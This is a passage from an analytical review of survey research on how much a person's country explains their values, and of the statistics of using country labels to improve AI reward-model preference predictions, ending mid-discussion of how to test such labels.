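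The surveys of values show a similar contrast. Saucier and colleagues asked students how much they agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority, and eta-squared was 0.24. In the WVS, the average ICC for desirable qualities in children was under 10%. WVS respondents choose up to five qualities from a list, so their answers show whether they picked obedience but not how strongly they feel about it. A parent who values obedience may leave it out because five other qualities seemed more important. The two surveys also asked about different qualities, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

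Grouping the same questions differently can change a topic's average. When Palikot and colleagues used the WVS questionnaire's own sections instead of the graduates' groupings, the average for economic values fell from 13% to below 10%. The closest individual questions are therefore a better guide to how much country matters for a particular kind of prompt than the average for a broad topic.

### Values have moved apart since 1981

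A between-country share also depends on when it is measured. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, studied WVS answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They selected 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each wave. Country averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

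Countries diverged most on tolerance and self-expression. Of the seven questions with the most divergence, six were about whether homosexuality, prostitution, euthanasia, divorce, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and the seventh was about whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The standard deviation of the country averages rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience.

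Australia and Pakistan show how this happened. When the WVS first surveyed each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did, so the gap had reversed and grown from 7 points to 31. On a scale from 0 (divorce is never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australia rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistan rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

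A gap of 31 points still leaves a lot of disagreement within both countries. About half of Pakistanis didn't name obedience, and almost one in five Australians did. If equal numbers of Australians and Pakistanis answered the question, the between-country share of the variance would be only 11%.

Jackson and Medvedev measured the spread of national averages. The between-country share also depends on how much people disagree within countries, which they found rose in some countries and fell in others, with no general trend. If that disagreement stayed constant on average, the share must have risen. An increase of 141% in the standard deviation multiplies the variance between countries by 5.8, which would raise a share of 5% to 23%. The 42% increase for obedience would raise the same share to about 10%.

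The 141% may overstate the change, because only about a dozen countries took part in the first wave and many others joined later. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated their overall analysis with 33 countries that had data from the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. Those countries' values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but the two later decades did not differ significantly. The divergence is therefore real, but most of it seems to have happened before about 2010.

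Growing wealth is part of the explanation, at least in the West. Of the national characteristics that Jackson and Medvedev tested, only GDP per person predicted how far a country's values were from the global median. The link was clear in Europe but not significant in Asia or Africa. In both Canada and Hong Kong, GDP per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Over the same period, the average rating for the justifiability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

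Meanwhile, countries in the same region became more alike. Geographical closeness predicted similar values weakly in the first wave (standardised effect 0.16) and more strongly in the seventh (0.35). By then, South Korea and Singapore resembled each other more than New Zealand resembled the Netherlands, although all four are rich. A developer with little data from one country may do better to use data from its neighbours than from an equally rich country on another continent.

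Countries with unusual values also tended to have less internal disagreement. Jackson and Medvedev give the examples of Sweden and Norway, where people broadly agree on tolerant values, and China and Ghana, where they agree on different ones. People in India and South Africa disagree more among themselves, and their national averages are closer to the global median. A country label should therefore be more informative about a Swede than about an Indian. The relationship was weak, however, and part of it may be arithmetic, because answers can't be very spread out if their average is near the end of a scale.

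### Schwartz's account of culture

On most topics, people in the same country share little that people elsewhere lack. This is a problem for the view that national cultures are important, if culture consists of the values that members of a society share. Schwartz, whose work with Fischer supplied some of this evidence, rejected that definition in a 2014 article. He argued that a society's culture is a system of values that lies outside any individual and that underlies and justifies the way the society's institutions work.

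On this view, people encounter their culture as a pressure. Schools, courts, employers and relatives reward some kinds of behaviour and punish others. In a society whose institutions reward ambition, a person who doesn't care about success still has to sit competitive exams and explain a modest career to their parents. People respond to the same pressure differently because their temperaments and experiences differ, so individuals can disagree widely even when the national culture is strong.

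Schwartz nevertheless measures culture by averaging individuals' answers. He reasons that cultural pressure shifts everyone's answers in roughly the same direction, while personal differences vary in many directions and largely cancel out. He therefore treats the national average as an indirect sign of the culture, which no single respondent reports.

This is a reasonable defence of comparing national averages, and the links between those averages and wealth, geography and religion suggest that they capture something real about societies. But the account is hard to test against survey data, because almost any amount of disagreement within a country would fit it. Averaging also works only if the pressure affects most people in a similar way. If strict religious schooling makes some students devout and turns others against religion, the average could stay the same even though the schooling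 affected everyone.

Schwartz's account suggests using the country label to tell a chatbot about the society around the user. It doesn't make the label any better at predicting what an individual values, because the between-country share stays the same whatever culture turns out to be. A woman in Pakistan who asks how to tell her family that she wants a divorce may see nothing wrong with divorce herself, but people in her country rate its justifiability at 0.15 out of 1 on average. Her country is weak evidence about her own opinion but much better evidence about the reaction she can expect. An answer that helps her prepare for that reaction could be useful whether or not she shares the majority's view.

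## Country compared with religion, education, ethnicity and other groupings

A country label leaves most of the variation in values unexplained, but that is a reason to drop it only if another label works better. A developer could instead ask users for their religion, education, income or ethnic group, or combine several.

Labels are hard to compare fairly. A label with 30 categories can fit the data more closely than a label with two. Labels also overlap. Most Hindus in a worldwide survey live in India, for example, so a difference between countries can be mistaken for a difference between religions, or the reverse. The ranking of labels can also depend on what they are used to predict.

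### Ethnic groups within countries

Desmet and colleagues used the fixation index (FST) to measure how much values differ between ethnic groups in 76 countries, based on answers to the WVS and the European Values Study from 1981 to 2008. On average, only 1.2% of the variation within a country was between its ethnic groups. When they treated whole countries as the groups, the share was 7.4%, about six times as large. The share between ethnic groups was highest in India, but still below 7.4%.

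The 7.4% is lower than the averages in the surveys described above, probably in part because FST ignores the order of answers. On a ten-point scale, it treats the difference between 9 and 10 the same as the difference between 1 and 10.

The two percentages also have different bases, since the 1.2% for ethnic group is a share of the variation within a country and the 7.4% for country is a share of the variation worldwide. Adding ethnic group to country would therefore raise the explained share by 1.2% of the remaining 92.6%, from 7.4% to about 8.5%.

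Ethnicity is hard to code consistently, which may blur real differences. In Zambia, more than 99% of respondents were recorded as Black, so Desmet and colleagues grouped people by which of 18 languages they spoke at home. In Venezuela, everyone spoke Spanish, so the researchers grouped people by race.

They also ran a regression for each question in each country, predicting people's answers from age, sex, education and income, and then added ethnic group. Ethnicity made a statistically significant difference for 43% of questions, when chance would produce about 5%. But the explained variance rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%. With about 1,500 respondents per country, a survey can detect differences that are far too small to predict anyone's answer. Part of the rise is also noise, which any added labels would fit to some extent, and five meaningless labels would add about 0.3 percentage points.

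Together, the five traits explained less of the variation within a typical country than country explained worldwide. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures, but it suggests that the usual demographic labels are not obviously better than country.

Ethnic diversity is also almost unrelated to how much a country's people disagree, with a correlation of −0.03 across the 76 countries. Germany and South Korea have little ethnic diversity but a wide range of values, while Pakistan and Egypt have the opposite combination.

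### Religion, party and groups formed from the values themselves

Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) later asked, in *Endogenous Partitions*, how well any division of a country into two groups could capture differences in values. Within each of 81 countries, they grouped people by their answers to about 200 survey questions, ignoring their identities. They first used principal component analysis, which combines correlated questions into summary scores, and kept the two scores that captured the most variation. The k-means algorithm then split people into two groups so that each person was closer to the average of their own group than to the average of the other.

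This split accounted for 41.5% of the variation in the two summary scores. The table compares it with groups based on identity.

| Way of dividing a country's people | Average share of variation between the groups | A country where the share was high |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups formed from values | 41.5% | Thailand, 69.0% |
| Religion | 13.4% | – |
| Political party | 9.0% | United States, 14.7% |
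| Income | under 5% | Chile, 19.9% |
| Ethnicity | 3.4% | Nigeria, 22.5% |
| Gender | 1.3% | – |

Religion is the best of the identity labels, but its 13.4% can't be compared directly with the 7.4% for country, because the religion figure is based on summary scores and the country figure on single questions. Summary scores average out much of the noise in individual answers, which raises the share for every label. The share for ethnicity, for example, is 3.4% on summary scores but only 1.2% on single questions. If the share for religion shrank by the same factor, it would be about 5%. This crude estimate may be too high, because questions about religion often weigh heavily in the summary scores.

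The 41.5% is less impressive than it looks. If people's scores on one scale followed a bell curve, with no distinct groups, splitting them at the average would still put 64% of the variation between the two halves, because everyone in one half is above everyone in the other. Desmet and colleagues got 68.5% when they used one summary score, so their groups may be little more than the two halves of a continuous spread. The share also falls when the analysis includes more of what people disagree about. With 75 summary scores instead of two, it drops from 37.6% to 6.8% in Germany and from 42.1% to 8.4% in Canada. Even the best two-group label would therefore leave most disagreement within the groups.

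These groups also can't be used to label a new user, because assigning someone to one requires their survey answers. They are better used to show the most that any two-category label could achieve.

The last column of the table shows a more practical problem with using one other label in place of country. Ethnicity is informative in Nigeria and income in Chile, although neither matters much on average, so a developer would need to know the country to choose the right label.

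The best label can also change over time. In the United States, party accounted for less than 5% of the variation in values before 2000 and about 15% in the last decade, while the share for the two value-based groups stayed around 40%. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2025) conclude in *Latent Polarization* that Americans' values did not become more polarized over this period, but that party support came to align more closely with an existing division in values.

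*Does Country Equate with Culture?* estimates that about 80% of the variation in cultural values is within countries, and suggests that it may be better to speak of the cultures of professions, socio-economic classes, and free or oppressed societies than of countries. But political freedom describes a whole country, so everyone in a country gets the same label. Sorting countries into free and oppressed therefore can't explain more of the variation in the same data than the full list of countries does. It may help explain why countries differ, but it would give a reward model less information than the country's name.

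### Country against fifteen traits in Europe

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares country with a much longer list of traits. The 15 traits include education, occupation, income, religion, religiosity, immigration background, generation, political interest and time spent online. The data come from 50,116 people in the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel.

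The researchers put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each model every question 20 times, in English, and took its most common answer. They then scored how closely each respondent agreed with each model. On a five-point question, a matching answer scores 1, and each step between the two answers subtracts 0.2. A respondent's alignment score with a model is the average over all the questions that every model answered.

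Finally, they tested how well country and the 15 traits could predict the alignment scores of people held back from training:

- Country alone explained between 7.3% of the variance, for Mistral Large, and 27.8%, for Claude Opus 4.6. For the other eight models it explained between 15% and 22%.
- The 15 traits together explained about as much as country, or less.
- Country and the traits combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so each contains information that the other lacks.

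This is good evidence that country is not just a stand-in for the other traits. It may slightly understate how much those traits explain, because more than a fifth of respondents left out their income or time online, while everyone's country was known.

National differences could still come from the make-up of each population. If graduates agree more with language models, a country with many graduates will have a higher average score. To check this, the researchers gave more weight to people who were unusual for their own country but common in the whole sample, so that every country had roughly the same mix of traits. The spread of the national averages fell by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model. But the weighting didn't fully even out religious denomination, which was one of the traits most strongly related to alignment, so some of the remaining gap between countries may be due to religion.

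The largest gap between countries was 0.09, between Sweden and Bulgaria. The largest gap for any other trait was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. Part of this difference is expected, because the extremes of 30 groups are usually further apart than those of a handful.

#### Agreement with a model is not a value

These results measure how much people agree with a language model, not what they value. If a model answers 3 on a five-point question, people who answer 1 and people who answer 5 all score 0.6, although the two groups hold opposite views. When a model often answers in the middle of the scale, as Mistral Large does, the score partly measures how moderate a person's answers are. A trait could therefore predict values well but alignment with the model badly, or the reverse.

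The score is also an average over about 45 questions. Averaging cancels much of the noise in single answers, so country can explain a larger share of the variance in the score than in answers to a typical question. A figure of 20% here doesn't mean country explains 20% of the variance in people's views on, say, adoption by same-sex couples.

The results also depended on which questions were used. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions that measure Schwartz's basic values, country explained much less for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium, both in absolute terms and relative to the 15 traits. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with country still well ahead. The general pattern fits the earlier finding that Schwartz's values differ less between countries than views on religion or sexuality do.

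The researchers suggest that answers to the broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and media as well as personal values. These questions are probably still the better guide for a developer whose users ask about practical matters.

For every model except Mistral Large, the researchers gained little by allowing the effect of one trait to depend on another or on the country. A trait such as education or religiosity seems to shift agreement with the models by about the same amount across Europe, so a developer could combine country and traits by adding their effects, without estimating a separate pattern for each country. The results for Nigeria and Chile suggest that this wouldn't hold worldwide.

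### DVMap and detailed profiles

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should move from national labels to detailed demographic profiles. They described WVS respondents by 11 traits: country, gender, age, marital status, parenthood, income, occupation, type of employer, education, religion and language. They report that religion, income or occupation matters more than country for predicting some kinds of values. They also trained language models to predict a person's answers from the full profile.

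#### How the importance measure works

The ranking comes from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits respondents into groups with more similar answers, using one trait at a time, such as whether they are religious. A trait's importance is the total gain in similarity from the splits that use it.

This measure can understate the importance of country because it divides importance among traits that carry the same information. Someone who speaks Japanese at home almost certainly lives in Japan, so a tree can separate Japanese respondents by language without using country. A random forest makes this more likely, since each split usually considers only a random selection of the traits.

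In an invented example, country improves the predictions by 10 units and religion by 7. If language duplicates country perfectly, the trees will use each about half the time. Country and language then get 5 units each, and religion ranks first, even though country is the better predictor. Religion's score can also include some of country's contribution, because a split that separates Hindus from everyone else mostly separates Indians from everyone else.

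The measure can also be biased in country's favour. A trait with many categories offers more ways to split the data, and some splits will fit by chance. Unless the researcher checks the splits on new respondents, this inflates the importance of country and occupation compared with gender. The ranking therefore doesn't settle whether religion or income predicts better than country. A more useful test would remove country and language together, retrain the model, and measure how much worse it predicts new respondents' answers. The same could be done for religion and for income.

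#### Who passes the consensus filter

Zhu and colleagues wanted to train only on profiles whose members agree. For each profile and question, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the proportion of people with that profile who chose answer $j$. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer, and they discarded every case where it was higher.

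A profile with only one member always passes the consensus filter, because one person can't disagree with themselves. With 11 traits, most profiles have one member. Zhu and colleagues report that only 32.8% of their samples shared a profile with another, so the other 67.2% passed automatically. The filter removed 9.2% of samples, all of which must have come from the shared profiles. If these percentages have the same base, the filter removed 28% of the samples in shared profiles, and about three-quarters of the final "high-consensus" data came from single-member profiles, where consensus can't be tested.

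Even for shared profiles, passing is weak evidence that a group agrees. Suppose 90% of people call family very important and the rest call it fairly important. Two people chosen at random will agree 82% of the time, so a profile with two members will usually pass even if the 11 traits are unrelated to their views.

The filter seemed to help a little. A four-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data was right 47.9% of the time, compared with 46.5% when Zhu and colleagues kept the profiles whose members disagreed and used the majority answer. But they also took the test questions from the filtered data, which may favour the model trained on it. The test also leaves out profiles whose members are known to disagree, where a detailed label would be most likely to mislead.

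#### Country is still in the profile

Country is one of the 11 traits in *DVMap*, so the paper doesn't show that a developer can leave country out. In one of its examples, the right answer depends on country. A non-religious, highly educated woman in China is asked whether making her parents proud is one of her main goals. The untrained model infers from her education and lack of religion that it isn't. The trained model gets the answer right by taking China's Confucian culture into account.

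Zhu and colleagues also tested their models on eight countries that were not in the training data, including Nigeria, Iran and Australia. The accuracy of their largest model rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they conclude that values depend largely on personal traits that work similarly across countries. The result is consistent with that, but the gain could also come from knowledge of each country, because every test profile still included the country's name and the underlying language model had presumably been trained on a lot of text about it. To separate the two explanations, they would have to repeat the test with country and language removed.

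The best-supported conclusion is that detailed profiles can add to the information that country provides, though the gain may be modest. On new profiles from the ten training countries, the largest specially trained model chose the right answer 48.6% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o without that training (48.5%). Accuracy was also much lower on questions that divided people more, with a correlation of −0.86 between a question's entropy and accuracy.

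### The case for nations as cultural units

Some researchers think that comparisons of explained variance miss the point. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, regard culture as collective, not individual, as Schwartz does. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field in which people are at various distances from the centre. In their view, religion, region or ethnic group also pulls on people, but these subcultures stay within the nation's orbit.

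Their evidence relies on averaging out individual differences, which they call the "miracle of aggregation". Once individuals are grouped into towns or regions, nations account for most of the variation in values between those places, as Welzel (2021) summarises in *Nationology*.

This is compatible with a small between-country share. Suppose that country accounts for 10% of the variation among individuals, regional differences within countries for 3%, and differences among people in the same region for 87%. Averaging 200 people per region shrinks the 87 units of individual variation to 0.4. Of the 13.4 units that remain, 10 are between countries, so country accounts for about 75% of the variation among regional averages, but still only 10% of the variation among individuals.

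Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, made a similar argument with WVS data on 299 regions in 28 countries. They grouped the regions by their values and found that regions of the same country mostly ended up together, which supports treating national culture as a meaningful concept. If national borders had no connection with values, regions near a border would often resemble their foreign neighbours more than the rest of their own country.

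Regions within a country can also pass tests of this kind, so their averages can be meaningful even where there is a recognisable national average. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* used answers from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions and found that the regions differed along a scale from individualism to collectivism, much as countries do.

More important for reward models, Akaliyski and colleagues also report that ethnic, linguistic, religious and various socio-demographic groupings add a negligible amount to the variance that nations already explain. The ethnicity figures are consistent with this, since adding ethnicity to country would raise the explained share only from 7.4% to about 8.5%. But in the European results, adding 15 traits to country explained substantially more of the variance in alignment scores. The difference may come from the outcome measured or from the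 number of traits used at once. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that a user's religion adds nothing once the country is known, especially for questions about religion or sexuality.

### Many small differences can identify a country

Another argument for taking countries seriously is that people's answers to a whole survey can reveal where they live, even if no single answer reveals much. In the earlier example of two countries with a between-country share of 10%, the averages were 0.67 within-country standard deviations apart. Suppose someone has to guess which of the two countries a person comes from, using only their answer to one question. The best method is to choose the country whose average is closer to the answer, and it is right 63% of the time. (The earlier figure of 68% was for a different task, in which one person came from each country.)

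Now suppose there are $k$ such questions, with the same gap on each, and that the answers are independent among people in the same country. The guesser can add up the evidence, and the probability of being right becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the gap on each question and $\Phi$ is again the proportion of a bell curve below a given value.

| Number of independent questions | Correct guesses of the country |
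|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

The accuracy rises because differences between countries add up faster than differences between individuals. Over 25 questions, the gap between the countries' average totals is 25 times as large as on a single question, but the spread of individual totals is only five times as large, because people who score high on one question often score low on another.

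Real answers are correlated. Someone who believes in heaven probably also believes in hell, so the second answer adds little. If every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.2 within each country, and one country scored higher on all of them, the guesser would identify the country only 76% of the time from 25 questions, and never more than 77% of the time from any number. The guesser does better when the countries differ in a pattern that is unusual among individuals. For example, one country might be both more religious and more trusting, even though those traits rarely go together in individuals.

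Desmet and colleagues pooled WVS respondents from China, Zimbabwe and the United States and used their algorithm to sort them into three groups based only on their answers. One group contained 96.5% of the Chinese respondents, another 98.2% of the Zimbabweans and the third 79.5% of the Americans. These countries are on three continents, so this was a fairly easy test. When they divided Germans into two groups using a survey from 1997, 76.7% of East Germans fell into the same group, but more than a third of that group's members were West Germans.

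#### Why the reverse guess is harder

A person's values can reveal their country well even if their country reveals little about their values. With a single question, though, guessing the country from the answer is as hard as guessing the answer from the country. In the example, if we know whether someone's answer is above or below the midpoint between the countries' averages, we can guess their country correctly 63% of the time. Guessing the side of the midpoint from the country is equally accurate.

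Adding questions to a survey makes it easier to guess a person's country from their answers, but not to guess any one answer from their country. In this example, a person's 25 answers together can make their nationality almost certain. A guess at a single answer is still right 63% of the time, however many other questions the survey contains, because it relies on the country alone. On average, a person is on their own country's side of the midpoint on about 16 of the 25 questions and on the other country's side on nine.

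A reward model usually has the harder task of predicting one choice from the user's country, such as whether the user wants the religious or the secular reply to a message about a loss. The 95% figure shows that the two countries differ, but it doesn't make that prediction more accurate.

Country could be more useful if a choice depended on many values at once. Suppose a preference depended equally on all 25 values in the example. If countries that scored high on one value scored high on all of them, the between-country share of the preference would be $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/25)$, or 74%. If national differences on one value were unrelated to those on the others, they would average out as fast as individual differences, and the share would stay at 10%. The alignment scores in the European study are similar averages, over about 45 questions, and country explained between 15% and 22% of their variance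 for most models. That is closer to 10% than to 74%, although the scores measure agreement with a model, and countries differed more on some questions than on others.

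## How much a country label can improve a preference prediction

A developer who adds country to a reward model wants to know how many more choices the model will predict correctly. The between-country share of variance is only loosely related to that gain. Country can raise accuracy by ten percentage points on one prompt and not at all on another with a similar share.

### Three parts of a preference

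Take one prompt and two possible answers, X and Y. A person's preference margin is how much more they like X than Y, so they choose X if the margin is above zero. For person $i$ in country $c$, it has three parts:

$$m_{ic} = \mu + \gamma_c + \delta_i$$

The shared part $\mu$ is the average margin across all users. The country part $\gamma_c$ is how far the average in country $c$ is from $\mu$. The individual part $\delta_i$ is how far the person's margin is from their country's average, including any noise in how they chose that day.

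A global reward model can learn only $\mu$, while one that also takes the country as input can learn $\mu + \gamma_c$. Neither can learn $\delta_i$, because two people from the same country who send the same prompt give the model identical inputs.

To benefit from a country label such as Brazil, the model has to learn which kinds of answer people in Brazil like more than people elsewhere do. Raising every score equally for Brazilian users wouldn't change its predictions, because only the differences between scores matter.

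Researchers have already fitted models with some of these parts. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 chatbots. They estimated an overall score for each chatbot, plus adjustments for the user's age, ethnicity and politics. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split a reward model into a shared part and a part for each user, with no country part in between.

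### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose that a proportion $p_c$ of people in country $c$ prefer X, and that a proportion $w_c$ of all users live there. With only the country to go on, the best prediction is whatever the country's majority prefers, which is right for everyone in that majority. The highest possible accuracy on this prompt is therefore the average size of the national majorities:

$$A_{\text{country}} = \sum_c w_c \max(p_c,\, 1-p_c)$$

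A larger model or more training data can't raise this limit. Without the country label, the best prediction is whichever option most users prefer, which gives an accuracy of $\max(\bar{p},\, 1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the proportion of all users who prefer X.

In countries whose majority agrees with the overall majority, both models make the same prediction, so the label changes nothing. In a country with a flipped majority, the global model is right only for the minority, and the country label makes the prediction right for the majority instead. The gain is therefore

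$$A_{\text{country}} - A_{\text{global}} = \sum_{\text{flipped } c} w_c\, |2p_c - 1|$$

It depends on how many users live in countries with flipped majorities, and on how large those majorities are.

### Two cases

The table shows two prompts, each answered by people in two equally large countries.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer X in country A | 60% | 80% |
| Prefer X in country B | 40% | 65% |
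| Between-country share | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Best accuracy without country | 50% | 72.5% |
| Best accuracy with country | 60% | 72.5% |
| Information gain | 0.029 bits | 0.021 bits |

On the first prompt, users overall split evenly, so a global model can reach only 50% accuracy. Adding the country label raises this to 60%. On the second prompt, most people in both countries prefer X, so the best prediction is X with or without the label.

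The countries differ nearly as much on the second prompt as on the first. If individual parts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the country parts are ±0.25 on the first prompt and ±0.23 on the second. But the shared part is zero on the first prompt and 0.61 on the second, where neither country part is large enough to reverse it.

The label does improve the predicted probabilities on the second prompt. A global model gives everyone a 72.5% chance of preferring X, while a model with the country label can correctly give 80% in one country and 65% in the other. Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in bits, with an even split between two answers equal to one bit. Adding the label lowers the average entropy from 0.849 to 0.828 bits per comparison. This is an information gain of about 0.02 bits, or only 2.4% of the uncertainty.

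When the between-country share is small, the information gain in bits is roughly 0.72 times the share, which is why the two prompts have similar gains. The gain in accuracy is much harder to predict from the share. On a single prompt with a share of $s$, it can be anything from zero to $\sqrt{s}/2$, which is 5 percentage points for a share of 1%, 10 points for 4% and 16 points for 10%. It reaches this upper limit when users are evenly split overall and the national majorities are equally large but favor opposite responses, as on the first prompt.

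The size of the share therefore doesn't show whether the country label is useful. If 95% of people in one country and 70% in the other prefer X, the share is larger, at 11%, but the label doesn't improve accuracy because the best guess is X in both countries.

The value of better probabilities depends on how the developer uses the scores. A system that always serves the higher-scoring answer would serve X to everyone on the second prompt, so its users would notice no difference. Some methods for training chatbots also use the size of the score difference, so better probabilities could help there. *PEBS* adjusted a reward model's scores to the way each PRISM participant used the rating scale. The adjustments cut the error in predicted ratings by 8.6% but didn't change which answer scored higher, so the model still picked the preferred answer in 68.3% of pairs.

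### The cost of splitting the data

The ceiling assumes that the model has learned each country's true majority on each kind of prompt. In practice, the model has to estimate each majority from that country's annotators, and there may be very few of them.

The reward model in *PEBS* used 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 PRISM participants, or about 19 each. A country with 20 participants would supply fewer than 400. A developer who trained a separate model on only those comparisons would discard more than 98% of the data, which could help the model learn what people generally like.

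Even 400 comparisons overstates how much there is to learn from, because each person's comparisons share that person's tastes. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much people in a country like religious answers in general. If real differences between people have a variance of 1 and the noise in a single choice has a variance of 3, the sampling variance of the estimate from $J$ people making $n$ comparisons each is

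$$V = \frac{1}{J} + \frac{3}{Jn}$$

With 20 people making 19 comparisons each, $V$ is 0.058. Doubling the comparisons per person lowers it only to 0.054, but keeping the total at 380 and collecting each comparison from a different person would lower it to 0.011. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a similarly structured limit on a preference model's error, in which more comparisons per person shrink only one of two sources of variance. A developer who wants to learn about a country should therefore recruit more people there before asking existing annotators for more comparisons.

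Kirk and colleagues showed that small groups can give unreliable results. When they repeatedly drew 100 PRISM participants at random and ranked the 21 chatbots by their preferences, the top ten changed considerably by chance alone. They also drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their representative American and British samples and let each group choose one chatbot for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a chatbot that the wider population liked less.

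### Partial pooling

A developer doesn't have to choose between one global estimate and a separate estimate for every country. Partial pooling combines them:

$$\hat{p}_c = \omega_c\, \hat{p}_c^{\,\text{own}} + (1-\omega_c)\, \hat{p}^{\,\text{global}}, \qquad \omega_c = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_c}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true country figures and $V_c$ is the sampling variance of the estimate from country $c$'s own data. The weight $\omega_c$ has the same form as the reliability of a national average. When a country has little data, its estimate shrinks most of the way to the global figure, and as data accumulates it moves toward the estimate from the country's own data.

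Suppose there are many countries. In half of them, 60% of people prefer X, and in the other half, 40% do. The global figure of 50% is wrong by 10 percentage points in every country. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of each method when each person in the sample makes one choice.

| People sampled in the country | Weight on the country's own data | Error of global figure | Error of country's own figure | Error with partial pooling |
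|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 10 points | 20 points | 8.9 points |
| 24 | 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 7.1 points |
| 96 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points | 4.5 points |
| 384 | 94% | 10 points | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |

The country's own figure is less accurate than the global one when it comes from fewer than 24 people, and in general whenever $V_c$ is greater than $\tau^2$. If a share $s$ of the variance is between countries and each person makes one choice, the break-even sample is $(1-s)/s$ people, which is 9 for a share of 10% and 99 for a share of 1%. A separate estimate therefore needs more data when countries differ less.

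Estimating preferences separately for each country can also lower accuracy. On the second prompt in the earlier table, 65% of people in country B prefer X. If a developer has only ten annotators there and predicts whatever most of them chose, tossing a coin if they tie, the prediction will match the country's minority preference 17% of the time. Expected accuracy in country B is then 60%, compared with 65% for the global model, which predicts X.

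Partial pooling makes such mistakes rarer, but the model then needs more data to detect a country whose majority really does differ from the global one. If the global figure is 60%, the country's own figure is 45% and each gets half the weight, the combined estimate is 52.5%, so the model still predicts the global majority's choice.

*PEBS* applied the same formula to individual raters in PRISM. Separate estimates for each person matched the global estimate only once there were 20 ratings per person, while partial pooling did better than the global estimate from five ratings onward. With about three ratings per person, partial pooling did slightly worse than ignoring the person's ratings. The weights have to be estimated too, so partial pooling isn't guaranteed to help in practice.

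Developers may be doing something close to partial pooling without using the formula. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) points out that partial pooling is equivalent to fitting a model with a penalty for moving away from the population average. Briefly fine-tuning a global reward model on one country's comparisons probably has a comparable effect, because the model starts from the global scores and a short training run changes them only slightly.

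A developer could also shrink a country's estimate toward its region's average rather than the global average, since neighbouring countries tend to have similar values. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* found that averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries predicted a European country's average answers better than either of the two language models it tested.

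### A fair test of the label

A country-conditioned model can appear to work for reasons that have nothing to do with country, so the comparison needs several controls.

The developer should first hold out whole users, so that nobody in the test data also appears in the training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, with and without each annotator's age, gender, race and education. These traits improved predictions for annotators who also appeared in the training data, but made almost no difference for new ones. The improvement was concentrated among people with a unique combination of traits, which suggests that the model was using the combination to identify them. A country label could also identify individuals if the dataset contains only one or two people from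 that country.

All of the annotators in that study were American, so it didn't test country. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that demographic traits did help predict individual ratings, with race among the most useful. Because the results differ between studies, the effect of a label has to be tested for each task.

#### The right global model

A country model needs to be compared with a global model trained on as much relevant data. Oh and colleagues held out 15% of users in each country, but they compared their country models with the reward model they had started from, which they had not trained on PRISM. Any improvement could come from learning about the country or from learning what PRISM's prompts and short answers are like.

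Two global models would separate these explanations. The first should be trained on the same number of PRISM comparisons as the country model, drawn from a mixture of countries. If the country model beats it, that country's data is more useful for its own users than an equal amount of mixed data. The second should be trained on all the PRISM comparisons. It is a harder baseline to beat, and the one that matters to a developer deciding whether to split the data by country.

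Both models also have to predict the same people's choices. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested language models with and without a demographic profile and scored both sets of predictions against the same group's answers. For models without instruction training, the profile produced a small average gain of 0.014, or 0.032 when predictions were scored against the group's majority answer. Instruction-trained models gained almost nothing on either measure. Because the choice of score can more than double the measured gain, a developer should report both accuracy and information gain.

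#### Shuffled and swapped labels

Shuffling the labels shows how much of an improvement comes from the extra flexibility they give the model. The developer randomly reassigns countries among the annotators, keeping the number of annotators per country the same and giving each annotator one label for all of their comparisons, then retrains and retests the model. If the real labels were useless, the model trained on them would outperform all of the models from 19 shuffles by chance only one time in 20.

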